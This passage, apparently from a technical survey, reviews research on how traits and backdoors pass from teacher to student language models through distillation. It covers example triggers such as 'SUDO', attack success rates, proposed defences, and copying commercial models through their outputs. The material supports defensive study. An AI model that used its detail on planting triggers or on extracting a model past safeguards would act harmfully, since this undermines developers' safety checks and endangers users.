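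Traits may also pass between different models if the prompts cover a wide range of subjects, according to a recent finding cited in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). Evidence is mixed on whether subliminal learning survives rewriting of the data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the effect, but Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, cite others in which it survived.

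### Why a small step moves the student towards the teacher

A model with one shared weight shows how a student can pick up a preference from a teacher's numbers. Suppose a weight s starts at 0 and adds 3s to the logit for "owl" when somebody asks about animals, and 0.05s to the logit for the digit 7 when the model writes numbers. In the teacher, s is 1. If the ten digits are otherwise equally likely, the teacher writes a 7 about 10.46% of the time instead of 10%. A student that starts as the same model can match this only by raising s to 1, which also raises its logit for "owl" by 3. In a different model, the weight that affects the digit 7 might not affect the logit for "owl".

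Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result. As Egan and colleagues summarise it, a single small enough training step on any teacher output moves the student towards the teacher in parameter space, whatever the inputs.

The proof is short in outline. Let θ₀ be the parameters that both models start from, and suppose the teacher has since moved a small distance to θ₀ + d. Let J be the matrix that records how fast each output changes with each parameter at θ₀, for the inputs in the transfer set. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student minimises half the squared difference between the outputs, one step with learning rate η changes its parameters by

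Δ = η JᵀJd

The dot product with d shows whether this step points towards the teacher:

d · Δ = η dᵀJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher. If the teacher acquired its trait through a small gradient step on some trait loss, d points in the direction that lowers that loss. The student's step therefore lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged, even though the student never trains on it.

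The argument depends on J being the same for both models. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) uses the same fact in its single-step derivation. If the models start from different parameters, their J matrices differ, so the product is no longer a squared length and can be negative.

The product can also be zero. In the earlier example of stop signs and Post-its, Jd is zero if the teacher and student differ only in the trigger weight and no sign has a Post-it. The theorem is therefore compatible with the claim that distillation can remove a backdoor.

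It also covers only one training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that later steps may stop moving the student towards the teacher, especially if the teacher has moved far from the starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tests this on handwritten-digit classifiers and reports that the student's steps stayed aligned with the teacher throughout training and that this alignment contributed to the transfer.

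### What carries the trait

The theorem does not identify which tokens carry a trait, or what changes inside the student. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to a small number of divergence tokens, which are positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Nief and colleagues report that ignoring these positions during training eliminates the effect.

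An earlier proposal was that particular numbers share part of their representation with particular animals, so raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. But *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schrodi's team found students still acquired the trait when trained only on numbers without such a link.

Blank and colleagues looked for the change inside the student. A language model passes lists of numbers, called activations, from layer to layer. A steering vector is a fixed list that a researcher adds to the activations to change the model's behaviour. They computed two vectors:

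v_teacher = average activations with the trait prompt − average activations with a neutral prompt

v_student = average activations after training − average activations before training

During training, the student's vector turned towards the teacher's. To test whether the vector caused the transfer, the researchers removed v_teacher from the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote numbers. Students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the trait, although the teacher still had the trait prompt. When the researchers added v_teacher to a model without the trait prompt, its numbers passed on the trait. Cancelling the change along v_student in a trained student removed more than half of the trait, so one vector explains much, but not all, of the effect.

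The vector also helps predict which traits will pass to students. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector did not make Qwen prefer the animal, and students did not pick up the preference. Across 16 animals, the vector's effect on Qwen's preference and the shift in the students' preference had a correlation of 0.75. The role of the vector is also consistent with the need for a shared base model, because each model represents an animal with a different vector.

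Some of what Dubiński and colleagues transferred seems too complex for a single steering vector. They trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, then trained a student on the teacher's word lists and ordinary answers, with no digits or task-related words. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. A steering vector optimised directly for the task did about as well as the student, at 39%. But when the researchers added 0.5 to every input, the vector's score fell to 11% and the student's only to 29%. With two other random networks, the student did slightly worse than the linear formula, so the evidence comes from one favourable case.

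Liu and colleagues studied how the trait builds up during training. They scored each of the teacher's replies by its preference gap:

G = log P(reply | trait prompt) − average of log P(reply | neutral prompt)

The average gap over the teacher's own replies cannot be negative, because it equals an average of KL divergences. Each reply shifts the student slightly, and the shifts add up to a drift toward the trait. A single reply's gap correlated only weakly with its immediate effect (0.05 to 0.27). When the team sorted the replies into ten groups and trained a student on each, the group's average gap correlated strongly with the drift after 200 steps (0.77 to 0.85). Averaging over a group reduces noise, which would raise the correlation anyway, but the result still supports a gradual build-up.

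The same team turned this into a defence by penalising the student during training whenever its measured drift left a set range. With a malicious teacher, the penalty cut the student's rate of misaligned replies from 29.55% to 6.45%. A developer has to know the trait to measure the drift.

### Whether the effect depends on LoRA

Most of these experiments used LoRA, which changes each weight matrix it covers to

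W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is a frozen weight matrix, B and A are two thin matrices, and α scales the addition to W₀. The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, so a higher rank means more trainable numbers. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, while preferences for eagles, owls and wolves transferred best at around rank 32 or 64. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights.

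How often the trait appeared also depended on the system prompt. A student trained with Qwen's default prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same prompt. Without a system prompt, the rate was only 12.9%, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model, so a tester who removes the prompt could miss the trait.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, and other teams' results partly support this. Blank and colleagues also found that animal preferences did not transfer under full fine-tuning, or with plain gradient descent instead of the adaptive optimisers that developers normally use.

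But "artefact" seems too strong. Mansurov and colleagues trained all the weights of their students, and one result looks like subliminal learning. A student with 0.6 billion parameters was trained on 3,000 lists of numbers from a teacher that had been trained for ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. The student's score rose from 50.0% to 56.3%, whereas training on lists from an ordinary teacher lowered it from 50.0% to 47.4%. The student was smaller than its teacher, so the two had not started from the same parameters either. However, this was a single run, and the teacher had been trained to answer with one letter, so the student may have learned something about the format rather than about science.

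Cloud and colleagues found the strongest animal preferences in models they trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not publish its training method. LoRA is also common in commercial training services, so an effect that occurred only with LoRA could still affect many users.

### Why text needs more data than probabilities

In the shared-weight example, the teacher's probabilities immediately show that a 7 has a 10.46% chance. A student that sees only the digits has to estimate this from how often 7 occurs. With N digits, the standard error of that frequency is about 0.3/√N, so the student needs roughly 17,000 digits before the difference from 10% is twice the standard error.

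Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, measured the same difference in language models. They steered a teacher with a known vector, had it write lists of numbers, and trained only a matching vector in the student, so they could compare the two vectors directly. The student recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred lists when trained on the teacher's full probabilities, but fell well short of that when trained on the text alone, even with tens of thousands of lists.

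A few hundred lists therefore contained enough information, and the obstacle was the noise from sampling one token at a time. The team's analysis explains why this noise does so much damage. Some directions of the vector strongly affect the probabilities of the numbers, and others hardly affect them. If λ is the strength of a direction, the share of it that the student has recovered after k training steps with the full probabilities is

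1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

Strong directions come first and weak ones much later. With N sampled tokens, the noise in the gradient has a variance of about λ/N. Recovering a direction fully amounts to dividing the gradient by λ, so the variance of the error becomes

(λ/N) / λ² = 1/(Nλ)

A direction one hundredth as strong as another has an error ten times as large. Training longer on the same text makes this worse, because the student also learns the weak directions, along with their noise. More text from the teacher helps, even if it responds to the same prompts. An ordinary student trains far more than one vector, so the exact amounts of data will differ.

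Probabilities also carry information about words that the teacher never wrote. A list of numbers may contain no animals, but the teacher still gives "bear" some small probability at every position. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tested the effect of these probabilities in a small model by leaving 43 animal names out of the loss. Transfer of a preference for bears fell sharply but stayed above the baseline. Filtering the text would not have removed the part of the signal carried by the probabilities of those names.

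### Refusal backdoors in ordinary answers

Unlike an animal preference, which affects a model all the time, a backdoor should appear only when its trigger is present. Mansurov and colleagues tested whether backdoors pass through the same channels. Their teachers, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 4 billion, refused almost every request that contained the trigger. Each teacher had two students, one of its own size and one smaller.

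Three of the triggers were single rare strings: "BadMagic", "86465" and "19152". The fourth followed De Muri and colleagues' method of combining common words, in this case "name", "difference" and "many". The transfer sets were 3,000 ordinary questions with the teacher's answers, or 3,000 lists of numbers. Students trained either on the text or on the teacher's 1,000 highest logits at each position of the same text. The table gives the average share of triggered requests that the four students refused:

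| Training | Common-word trigger | All four triggers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Text, lists of numbers | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Text, ordinary answers | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Logits, lists of numbers | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| Logits, ordinary answers | 57.5% | 31.0% |

Training on the teacher's text transferred essentially none of the backdoor to the student, while training on its logits for ordinary answers transferred a large part of it. The highest rate, 85.5%, was for the Gemma student that was the same size as its teacher.

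The 57.5% applies only to the trigger that the researchers built from frequent words in the transfer data. The three rare strings averaged about 22%. Even that is surprising, because the single-trigger toy model predicts zero, and Sumit and colleagues found that a rare string barely transferred when the transfer set did not contain it.

One possible reason is that the students learned to refuse requests with anything odd in them. Some responses described "BadMagic" as invalid in a database query, or "19152" as a mistyped year. Mansurov and colleagues did not test similar strings that were not triggers, so the results do not show how precisely the students recognised the real triggers. They also ran no backdoor test with a clean teacher, and most results come from a single training run.

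The measured attack success rate also depended on how refusals were counted. The teachers had learned one fixed refusal sentence, which no student ever repeated exactly, so a test for that sentence would have given every student an attack success rate of 0%. The 85.5% comes from a language model that classified each reply as a refusal or not, regardless of wording.

### A backdoor in lists of numbers

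Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass on a backdoor through lists of numbers instead of ordinary text. They trained the teacher, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, to answer in French if the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. It answered in French for 95.5% of prompts with female names. The teacher then wrote the lists, and the researchers kept the half that were most typical of it, about 90,000 lists.

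The students started as the same model and learned from the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position, excluding any that could not occur in a list of numbers. On average, they answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names, and they never did so for prompts with male names or no name. The rate for female names that the teacher had not trained on was 20.2%. The three students' individual rates for female names varied widely, at 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8%.

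Training on text also worked, but it took far more data. One student trained on 4.5 million lists from a teacher that the researchers had steered with a vector rather than trained with LoRA. The student first answered in French after about 3.4 million lists. Its share of French answers reached 17.0% and ended at 8.5%.

These results depended heavily on where LoRA was applied. The students that reached 23.5% had LoRA additions only in the attention layers, which combine information from different positions. When LoRA also covered the other layers, at the same rank, the rate never exceeded 1.0%. Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge that restricting LoRA in this way is not realistic.

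### Whether the two studies conflict

One study found that backdoors do not pass through text, and the other found that they do. The experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Mansurov and colleagues | Dubiński and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, same size as the teacher or smaller | 9 billion parameters, same model as the teacher |
| Trigger | A rare string, or three common words | Any female name |
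| Planted behaviour | Refusing | Answering in French |
| Weights trained | All | LoRA only |
| Numbers, logits | 9.9% from 3,000 lists | 23.5% from 90,000 lists |
| Numbers, text | 2.1% from 3,000 lists | 8.5% from 4.5 million lists |

The difference in the amount of data is enough to explain why the results for text differ. Dubiński and colleagues used 1,500 times as many lists, and their student's answers showed no sign of the backdoor for the first three million, so they would also have found nothing if they had stopped at 3,000. Chen and colleagues' analysis predicts that a signal that is clear in the probabilities will appear in text only after a great deal of sampling.

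The trigger probably matters as well. A language model already distinguishes female names from male ones, so the student only has to connect that distinction to French. It has no such existing distinction between "BadMagic" and other strange words. But the data don't isolate the trigger's effect from the other differences, and one of Mansurov and colleagues' results does not fit this explanation. Training on logits from just 3,000 lists of numbers raised their larger Gemma student's refusal rate on requests containing "86465" from 5.5% to 35.0%. The digits of that trigger occur throughout the lists, which may have helped.

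Distilling from a model's text is safer than distilling from its logits, but it doesn't guarantee safety. If the text contains a backdoor's trigger, the student can still pick up the backdoor quickly, as Sumit and colleagues' text-only students did.

Some transfer sets contain millions of examples, including the 3.2 million worked solutions mentioned earlier. Many of these examples are much longer than a list of ten numbers, so each could carry more of the signal. Neither study tested ordinary text on that scale. The need for teacher and student to share a base model would still protect many students. DeepSeek's students, for example, started from Qwen and Llama models rather than R1's own base.

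### Finding a trait that nobody has named

Most defences against subliminal learning require the developer to know the trait. Egan and colleagues developed STIFLE (Shared Trait Identification From Learned Ensembles) to find unknown traits. It assumes that a trait changes the student in much the same way across tasks, while the skills the student learns differ by task.

The developer has one teacher produce several datasets, such as code, summaries and lists of names, and trains a separate copy of the base model on each. The change in the weights from dataset j is Δⱼ. The method computes the average change, Δ̄, and a matrix S that records how much the changes vary in each direction. The estimated direction of the trait is

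û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the change varies more between datasets. Suppose three datasets change a student by 1.1, 1.1 and 0.8 along the trait direction, and by 2, 6 and 4 along a skill direction at right angles to it. The average change is 1 for the trait and 4 for the skill, so it points mostly towards the skill. Dividing each average by its variance (0.02 for the trait and 2.67 for the skill) gives 50 and 1.5, so the estimate now points almost entirely towards the trait.

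To remove the trait from a student with weight change Δ, the developer subtracts part of the change along û:

θ = θ_base + Δ − α(Δ · û)û

Setting α = 0 changes nothing, and setting α = 1 removes the whole component along û. Egan and colleagues trained students on ten kinds of data and estimated the direction for each student from the other nine. In their main tests, which used preferences for owls and butterflies, some value of α up to 1 removed the preference without harming the student's performance on the task. Much larger values made the student mention the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France, which gives the developer a way to discover what the trait is.

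The experiments covered only animal preferences in one Qwen model with rank-8 LoRA. The developer needs several varied datasets from the same teacher, so someone who downloads a single finished dataset can't use the method. The method also always produces some direction, whether or not there is a trait, so a person has to interpret the result.

STIFLE has not yet been tested on backdoors. Egan and colleagues argue that if a trait varies too much between datasets for STIFLE to find, students will not reliably inherit it, so it is less dangerous. That argument is reasonable for a general disposition but less reassuring for a backdoor, which can do serious harm while staying inactive in almost every context.

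Starting the student from an unrelated base model is a simpler precaution, and it doesn't require knowing the trait. A smaller model from the teacher's own family may not be different enough. In Mansurov and colleagues' experiments, the smaller Gemma student still refused 56.5% of requests containing the common-word trigger after training on logits.

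## When the student writes the training text

On-policy distillation seems to close the most obvious route for a backdoor, because the student writes every reply and the teacher only scores it. A clean student refuses most harmful requests, so its training text is mostly refusals, and a developer who reads it finds little wrong.

But the teacher's scores can still carry the backdoor. Suppose the student receives a harmful request that contains the trigger. It gives "Sorry" a 99% probability as the first word and "Sure" 1%, and it writes "Sorry". For the same request, the backdoored teacher gives "Sure" 90%. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so "Sure" becomes more likely even though neither model wrote it.

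Three studies from late 2026 tested how much of a backdoor passes this way. Two come from overlapping teams at the Chinese company Alibaba, and the third from Stony Brook University and Amazon.

### Chatbots and a few triggered prompts

Fu and colleagues trained teachers to comply with harmful requests whenever an uncommon word appeared in the prompt. They put the word into a harmless background sentence. In one example, the triggered prompt mentions an atlas lying beside some notes, and the clean version mentions a map instead. Every teacher had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 85% and a false trigger rate (FTR) of at most 10%. The teachers had 3 to 32 billion parameters and the students 1 to 8 billion. Each student wrote one reply of up to 128 tokens to each of about 10,000 prompts.

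With a trigger exposure of 0.5%, or roughly 50 prompts, the students' ASR was between 31.7% and 71.7%, depending on the pair of models. The team then compared four kinds of distillation at 2% exposure, using the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the starting point for teacher and student:

| Method | Who writes the text | ASR | FTR | Conditional Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy, reverse KL | Student | 89.2% ± 8.8 | 15.8% ± 13.8 | 73.3 ± 11.8 points |
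| Sequence distillation | Teacher | 56.7% ± 10.4 | 6.7% ± 2.9 | 50.0 ± 13.2 points |
| Logit distillation, forward KL | Teacher | 61.7% ± 7.6 | 8.3% ± 2.9 | 53.3 ± 5.8 points |
| Logit distillation, reverse KL | Teacher | 53.3% ± 2.9 | 16.7% ± 12.6 | 36.7 ± 10.4 points |

The on-policy student had the highest ASR, but it also complied with more clean harmful requests than two of the others. The Conditional Gap accounts for this by subtracting FTR from ASR. On-policy distillation scored 27.5 points higher than forward-KL logit distillation on ASR and 20 points higher on the Conditional Gap.

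The error ranges are wide, and the paper doesn't give the number of test prompts or runs. Its figures fit three runs of 40 prompts each. For example, success rates of 80%, 90% and 97.5% average 89.2%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points. If the test was that small, one reply changes a run's result by 2.5 points. On-policy distillation plausibly outperforms the other methods, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

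Other planted behaviours transferred too. At 2% exposure, a trigger that flipped the student's verdict on film reviews had an ASR above 90% in all four pairs of models, and a trigger for talking like a pirate had an ASR of 69% to 77%.

A teacher can also pass on behaviour that needs no trigger through its scores. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made teachers that gave harmful answers in general and had them score students' replies to harmless prompts. These students became more misaligned than students trained on the teachers' text, and about as misaligned as students trained on the teachers' full probabilities for that text. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that about 5,000 student-written samples were enough to pass on a preference for an animal when the teacher and student shared a base model.

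### Removing or scrambling the teacher's signal

A student that sometimes complies with a harmful request might reinforce its own mistake, because the teacher then gives the harmful text high scores. Fu and colleagues tested this by deleting every harmful reply before the teacher scored the rest. The attack success rate still rose with exposure in much the same way, so the backdoor must also pass through the scores on harmless replies.

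They then changed the scores themselves. For each triggered prompt they had a clean prompt with the same meaning. Let ℓ_C and ℓ_T be the teacher's log probabilities for the next token on the clean and triggered versions. The team split them into a shared part and a difference:

M = (ℓ_C + ℓ_T)/2 and Δ = (ℓ_C − ℓ_T)/2

In the "Removed" condition, the student learned from softmax(M) on both versions of each prompt. If the teacher gives "Sure" 1% on the clean prompt and 90% on the triggered one, with the rest going to "Sorry", the student's target for "Sure" is 23% on both. In the "Misdirected" condition, half the pairs kept their original scores and the other half had them swapped. In a swapped pair, "Sure" would get 90% on the clean prompt and 1% on the triggered one. The difference within each pair was as large as before, but its direction no longer consistently matched the trigger.

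Removing the difference brought the Conditional Gap close to zero in all four pairs of models. Scrambling the difference also shrank the gap, and sometimes reversed it. The prompts were the same throughout, so the triggered prompts alone could not have created the backdoor. Claiming that the student inherited the backdoor from its teacher requires a comparison with a clean teacher, and this test comes close to one.

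Part of the result follows from the design, since a student whose targets are the same with and without the trigger is not trained to distinguish the two cases. The Misdirected condition is more informative because it shows that large, unusual scores are not enough, and that they must also point in the same direction whenever the trigger appears.

### More training and different ways to score

*Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* considers the case where developers use a teacher to make a chatbot safer. The researchers trained Qwen teachers with 3 and 7 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests more reliably unless the request ended in "SUDO". The transfer set had 1,000 clean prompts plus 10 to 100 with the trigger, which the paper calls poisoning rates of 1% to 10%.

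Before distillation, the 3-billion-parameter student complied with about 33% of harmful requests, with or without the trigger "SUDO". After distillation with 30 triggered prompts, it complied with 3.5% of harmful requests without the trigger and 66.1% of those with it. A developer who tested only requests without the trigger would conclude the training had worked very well.

The table gives the ASR after eight passes through the data. The FTR was below 5% in every case:

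| Teacher and student | 10 triggered prompts | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B to 3B | 2.4% | 66.1% | 73.7% | 71.9% | 75.4% |
| 7B to 7B | 1.4% | 49.7% | 82.7% | 66.9% | 74.0% |
| 3B to 1.5B | 0.7% | 0.8% | 20.1% | 39.7% | 98.4% |
| 7B to 3B | 0.8% | 0.5% | 7.3% | 9.9% | 52.3% |
| 7B to 1.5B | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 83.7% |

Students smaller than their teachers needed more triggered prompts, so compression offered some protection when there were few of them. More training weakened that protection. With 30 triggered prompts, the 1.5-billion-parameter student of the 3-billion-parameter teacher had an ASR of 0.8% after eight passes and 80.9% after 16. When the student also had 3 billion parameters, 10 triggered prompts were enough for an ASR of about 67% after 16 passes.

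The number of times the trigger appears in the student's training does not fully predict the result either. In the 3B-to-3B pair, 10 triggered prompts over 12 passes gave an ASR of 44.7%, while 30 over four passes gave 2.2%. The trigger appeared 120 times in both runs, but the first run included about three times as much training overall.

The attack's success also depends on how the developer computes the loss. Comparing probabilities for the whole vocabulary takes a lot of computation, so many developers compare only the student's k most likely tokens (top-k) or only the token that the student wrote (sampled-token). In the 12-pass run with 10 triggered prompts, sampled-token training gave an ASR of 1.9% instead of 44.7%. The researchers' explanation is that a harmful token gets direct feedback only if it is among the tokens compared. With top-k, "Sure" can get that feedback while the student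 keeps writing "Sorry", whereas sampled-token training requires the student to write "Sure" first.

The study has no error ranges, and some results vary widely between passes. With 50 triggered prompts, the 7B-to-7B student had an ASR of 48.3%, 33.7% and 82.7% after three consecutive passes. An automatic classifier judged whether replies were harmful, but not whether they were useful. In one published example, the student invents a meaning for the letters of "SUDO" and offers it as advice on insurance fraud, which would have little practical use.

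### A sharp threshold in image models

Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, tested models that answer questions about images. The trigger was a faint textured patch in the corner of a picture, and the planted behaviour was refusing to describe it. They tested each student on 1,000 clean images and the same 1,000 with the patch, and trained each pair of models three times. The table shows the ASR after 400 training steps, or 100 for InternVL:

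| Teacher and student | Highest exposure with no effect | Next exposure tested | The one after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B to 7B | 5% | 7.5%: 3.9% ± 6.8 | 10%: 99.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B to 7B | 10% | 12.5%: 99.4% ± 0.5 | 15%: 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B to 7B | 5% | 7.5%: 66.5% ± 57.6 | 10%: 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B to 3B | 7.5% | 10%: 72.8% ± 7.4 | 12.5%: 98.6% |
| InternVL2.5, 8B to 8B | 0% | 2.5%: 34.7% ± 30.2 | 5%: 97.5% |
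| InternVL2.5, 8B to 2B | 2.5% | 5%: 72.0% ± 14.2 | 7.5%: 85.0% |

The attack success rate rose from zero to nearly 100% as exposure increased by a few points. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. An average of 66.5% with a standard deviation of 57.6 is consistent with two runs near 100% and one at zero.

Reverse KL explains much of this pattern. Let q be the student's probability of starting a refusal and p the teacher's. If there are only two options, refusing and answering, a training step changes the student's logit for refusing in proportion to

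q(1 − q) · [log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q))]

With forward KL, the change is proportional to p − q. For a teacher with p = 90%, the two formulas give:

| Student's probability of refusing | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.067 | 0.89 |
| 20% | 0.573 | 0.70 |

Under reverse KL, a student that almost never refuses barely learns from the teacher's disagreement. Each step has more effect as q grows, and the effect is about 500 times as large in the last row as in the first. The backdoor therefore stays invisible for a long time and then appears quickly. By the paper's approximation, a student that starts at 0.01% needs about 60 times as much training on triggered images as one that starts at 1%. Forward KL doesn't cause this delay, and the team found that backdoors grew more gradually when students trained on the teacher's text with forward KL or ordinary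 sequence distillation.

Having the student write new replies during training mainly affected how soon transfer happened. In one experiment at 10% exposure, a student kept training on replies it had written before distillation began, while the teacher scored them as usual. After 400 steps, its ASR was 0.4%, compared with 74.0% for a student that wrote new replies at every step. After 800 steps, their ASRs were 98.9% and 98.1%. Deleting all refusals from the training text did not prevent transfer either. The six pairs of models still reached an ASR of 78% to 99.7%, whereas the same filter greatly weakened transfer through text written by the teacher.

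### How the results fit together

The chatbots in the earlier Alibaba study had an ASR of at least 31.7% at 0.5% exposure, while five of the six pairs of image models showed no effect at 2.5%. The number of triggered examples cannot explain this difference. Training included about 50 triggered prompts for the chatbots and, at 5% exposure, about 320 triggered images over 400 steps for an image student. Even at 5%, four of the six pairs showed no effect.

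The student's starting probability is a more likely explanation. Small chatbots already comply with some harmful requests, and the Qwen students complied with 16% to 33% of them before distillation. An image model almost never refuses to describe an ordinary photograph, so the formula predicts a much longer delay for it. The formula may also explain why the Qwen students had a threshold too, since their teachers' safety training was lowering the probability of compliance at the same time.

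The pirate results fit this explanation badly. An ordinary chatbot almost never talks like a pirate, yet 2% exposure was enough to teach the habit. So other differences may also matter. A word is probably easier for a model to detect than a faint patch, and the image students trained only a small set of LoRA weights. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time.

The two Alibaba studies also seem to conflict on whether on-policy distillation is more dangerous than the alternatives. They are compatible if on-policy transfer starts later but grows faster. In that case, the chatbots in the 2% comparison would already have passed their threshold. A developer can learn little about what happens later from a test early in training or at low exposure.

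Low exposure does not always protect the student. In a second attack, Fu and colleagues covered the whole image with a very faint random texture and trained the teacher to keep answering normally while giving more probability to words that begin a refusal. The user then distilled on clean public images. One student, a Qwen2.5-VL model with 3 billion parameters, refused 73.0% of triggered images and 5.0% of clean ones. The team suggests that textures in ordinary photographs weakly activate the teacher's response.

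That account is incomplete. The teacher was trained to give refusal words a probability of at most 20%, so a student that simply copied it should not refuse 73% of the time. The team acknowledges that the mechanism is unclear. Testing the same texture on a student of an untampered teacher would also make the result more convincing.

No outside group has yet repeated any of these experiments. The two Alibaba studies have the same two lead authors. The Stony Brook study is separate and supports the general claim that backdoors pass from teacher to student in on-policy distillation, but it used different models, a different trigger and a different method of making the teacher, so it does not confirm the Alibaba figures. Except for one 32-billion-parameter teacher, every model in the three studies had 13 billion parameters or fewer.

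### Two defences

Fu and colleagues propose a defence called Difference Gated Distillation, which compares the teacher's scores on two wordings of the same prompt:

1. The software looks for uncommon words in the prompt and replaces one with a synonym, such as "map" for "atlas". A language model checks that the meaning has not changed.
2. The student replies to the original prompt.
3. The teacher scores the reply twice, once with each wording.
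4. If the two sets of probabilities differ by more than a threshold τ at some position, the student learns from the scores for the rewritten prompt. Otherwise it learns from the original scores.

The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For the two distributions a and b, with m as their average, it is

s = ½ KL(a‖m) + ½ KL(b‖m)

A low threshold blocks more of the backdoor but also damages the student's ordinary abilities. The table shows this for the 3-billion-parameter Llama pair at 2% exposure. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions:

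| Threshold τ | ASR | FTR | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 4.2% | 55.7% | 53.2% |
| 0.0025 | 15.0% | 5.0% | 71.3% | 59.8% |
| 0.01 | 31.7% | 5.8% | 75.0% | 62.8% |
| 0.02 | 40.0% | 9.2% | 78.1% | 64.3% |

The team recommends 0.0025, which cut the ASR from 89.2% to 15.0%. ONION, an older defence that deletes words that look out of place, left an ASR of 30.8% and an FTR of 21.7%. Both defences removed most of the trigger's effect, leaving a Conditional Gap of 9.2 points for ONION and 10.0 points for difference gating. Difference gating did better mainly at keeping the student safe on clean requests.

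The developer does not need to know the trigger, but has to assume that it is an uncommon word with a usable synonym. The three common words in De Muri and colleagues' trigger would pass the first step untouched, and "SUDO" at the end of a request has no obvious synonym. The developer also can't choose the threshold as the team did, by measuring the ASR, because that requires knowing the trigger.

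The Stony Brook team's method, Lazy Defense, makes no assumption about what the trigger looks like. It uses sampled-token training but limits the feedback on each token, r = log(p/q), to a range from −τ to τ, where τ is now the largest feedback allowed. If the student writes "Sure" after giving it a probability of 1%, and the teacher gives it 90%, r is 4.5. A limit of 1 would cut that feedback to less than a quarter of its size. The limit doesn't change the feedback from small disagreements, which make up much of ordinary training.

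The table shows the ASR in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* for the three ways of training:

| Teacher and student | Triggered prompts | Passes | Top-k | Sampled-token | Lazy Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B to 1.5B | 30 | 16 | 80.9% | 20.5% | 0.8% |
| 3B to 1.5B | 50 | 12 | 91.3% | 18.6% | 1.0% |
| 3B to 1.5B | 50 | 16 | 96.1% | 80.4% | 20.2% |
| 3B to 3B | 50 | 8 | 73.7% | 58.4% | 45.0% |
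| 3B to 3B | 50 | 12 | 67.0% | 70.3% | 69.5% |

Limiting the updates delayed the backdoor, sometimes by several passes, but did not stop it. The students still learned to refuse clean harmful requests, with an FTR below 5% throughout. The researchers did not report whether the limit also slows learning in other areas, such as mathematics. A developer who uses the method has to stop training before the backdoor appears, but without the trigger has no direct way to tell when that is.

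## Copying a model through its outputs

In most of the attacks so far, the attacker supplied the teacher or the data, and the person training the student was the victim. With a commercial model, the teacher's owner can be the victim instead. A customer can send the model many prompts and train a rival model on the replies.

### From queries to a transfer set

The prompts and replies together form a transfer set for sequence distillation, which needs no access to the teacher's parameters. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that this method bypasses the defences US companies have built to stop anyone stealing their models' weights.

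In experiments, copiers have reproduced much of an image classifier's accuracy with a modest number of queries. In *HoneypotNet*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) used several published copying methods on classifiers they had trained themselves. With one method, KnockoffNets, the copier had none of the original training images. It sent 30,000 general photographs to each classifier and trained a new network on the probabilities that came back. A classifier for 256 kinds of object was 77.1% accurate, and its copy was 73.3% accurate. A classifier for 200 species of bird was 78.4% accurate, and its copy was 61.3% accurate.

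Someone copying a chatbot can choose prompts that exercise a particular skill, such as programming, and train a rival model on the replies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes other kinds of prompts. Some asked its model Claude to grade other answers, which gives the rival a reward signal for reinforcement learning, and others produced tasks for the rival to practise on.

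Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This text can contain steps that the final answer omits, so it is especially useful for training. Providers usually hide it and show the customer a summary.

### Why safeguards may not reach the copy

Providers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and they also use safeguards outside the model. Separate classifiers check prompts and replies, and staff close the accounts of customers who misuse the service. A copy trained on the model's outputs has none of these outside safeguards, because they are not part of the outputs.

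A student model learns its teacher's refusals only if they are in the transfer set. A company that wants programming skill has little reason to send harmful requests, and it can delete any refusals it receives. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* raises the further problem that harmless replies about defending computers may also make the student better at attacking them, because finding a software flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it.

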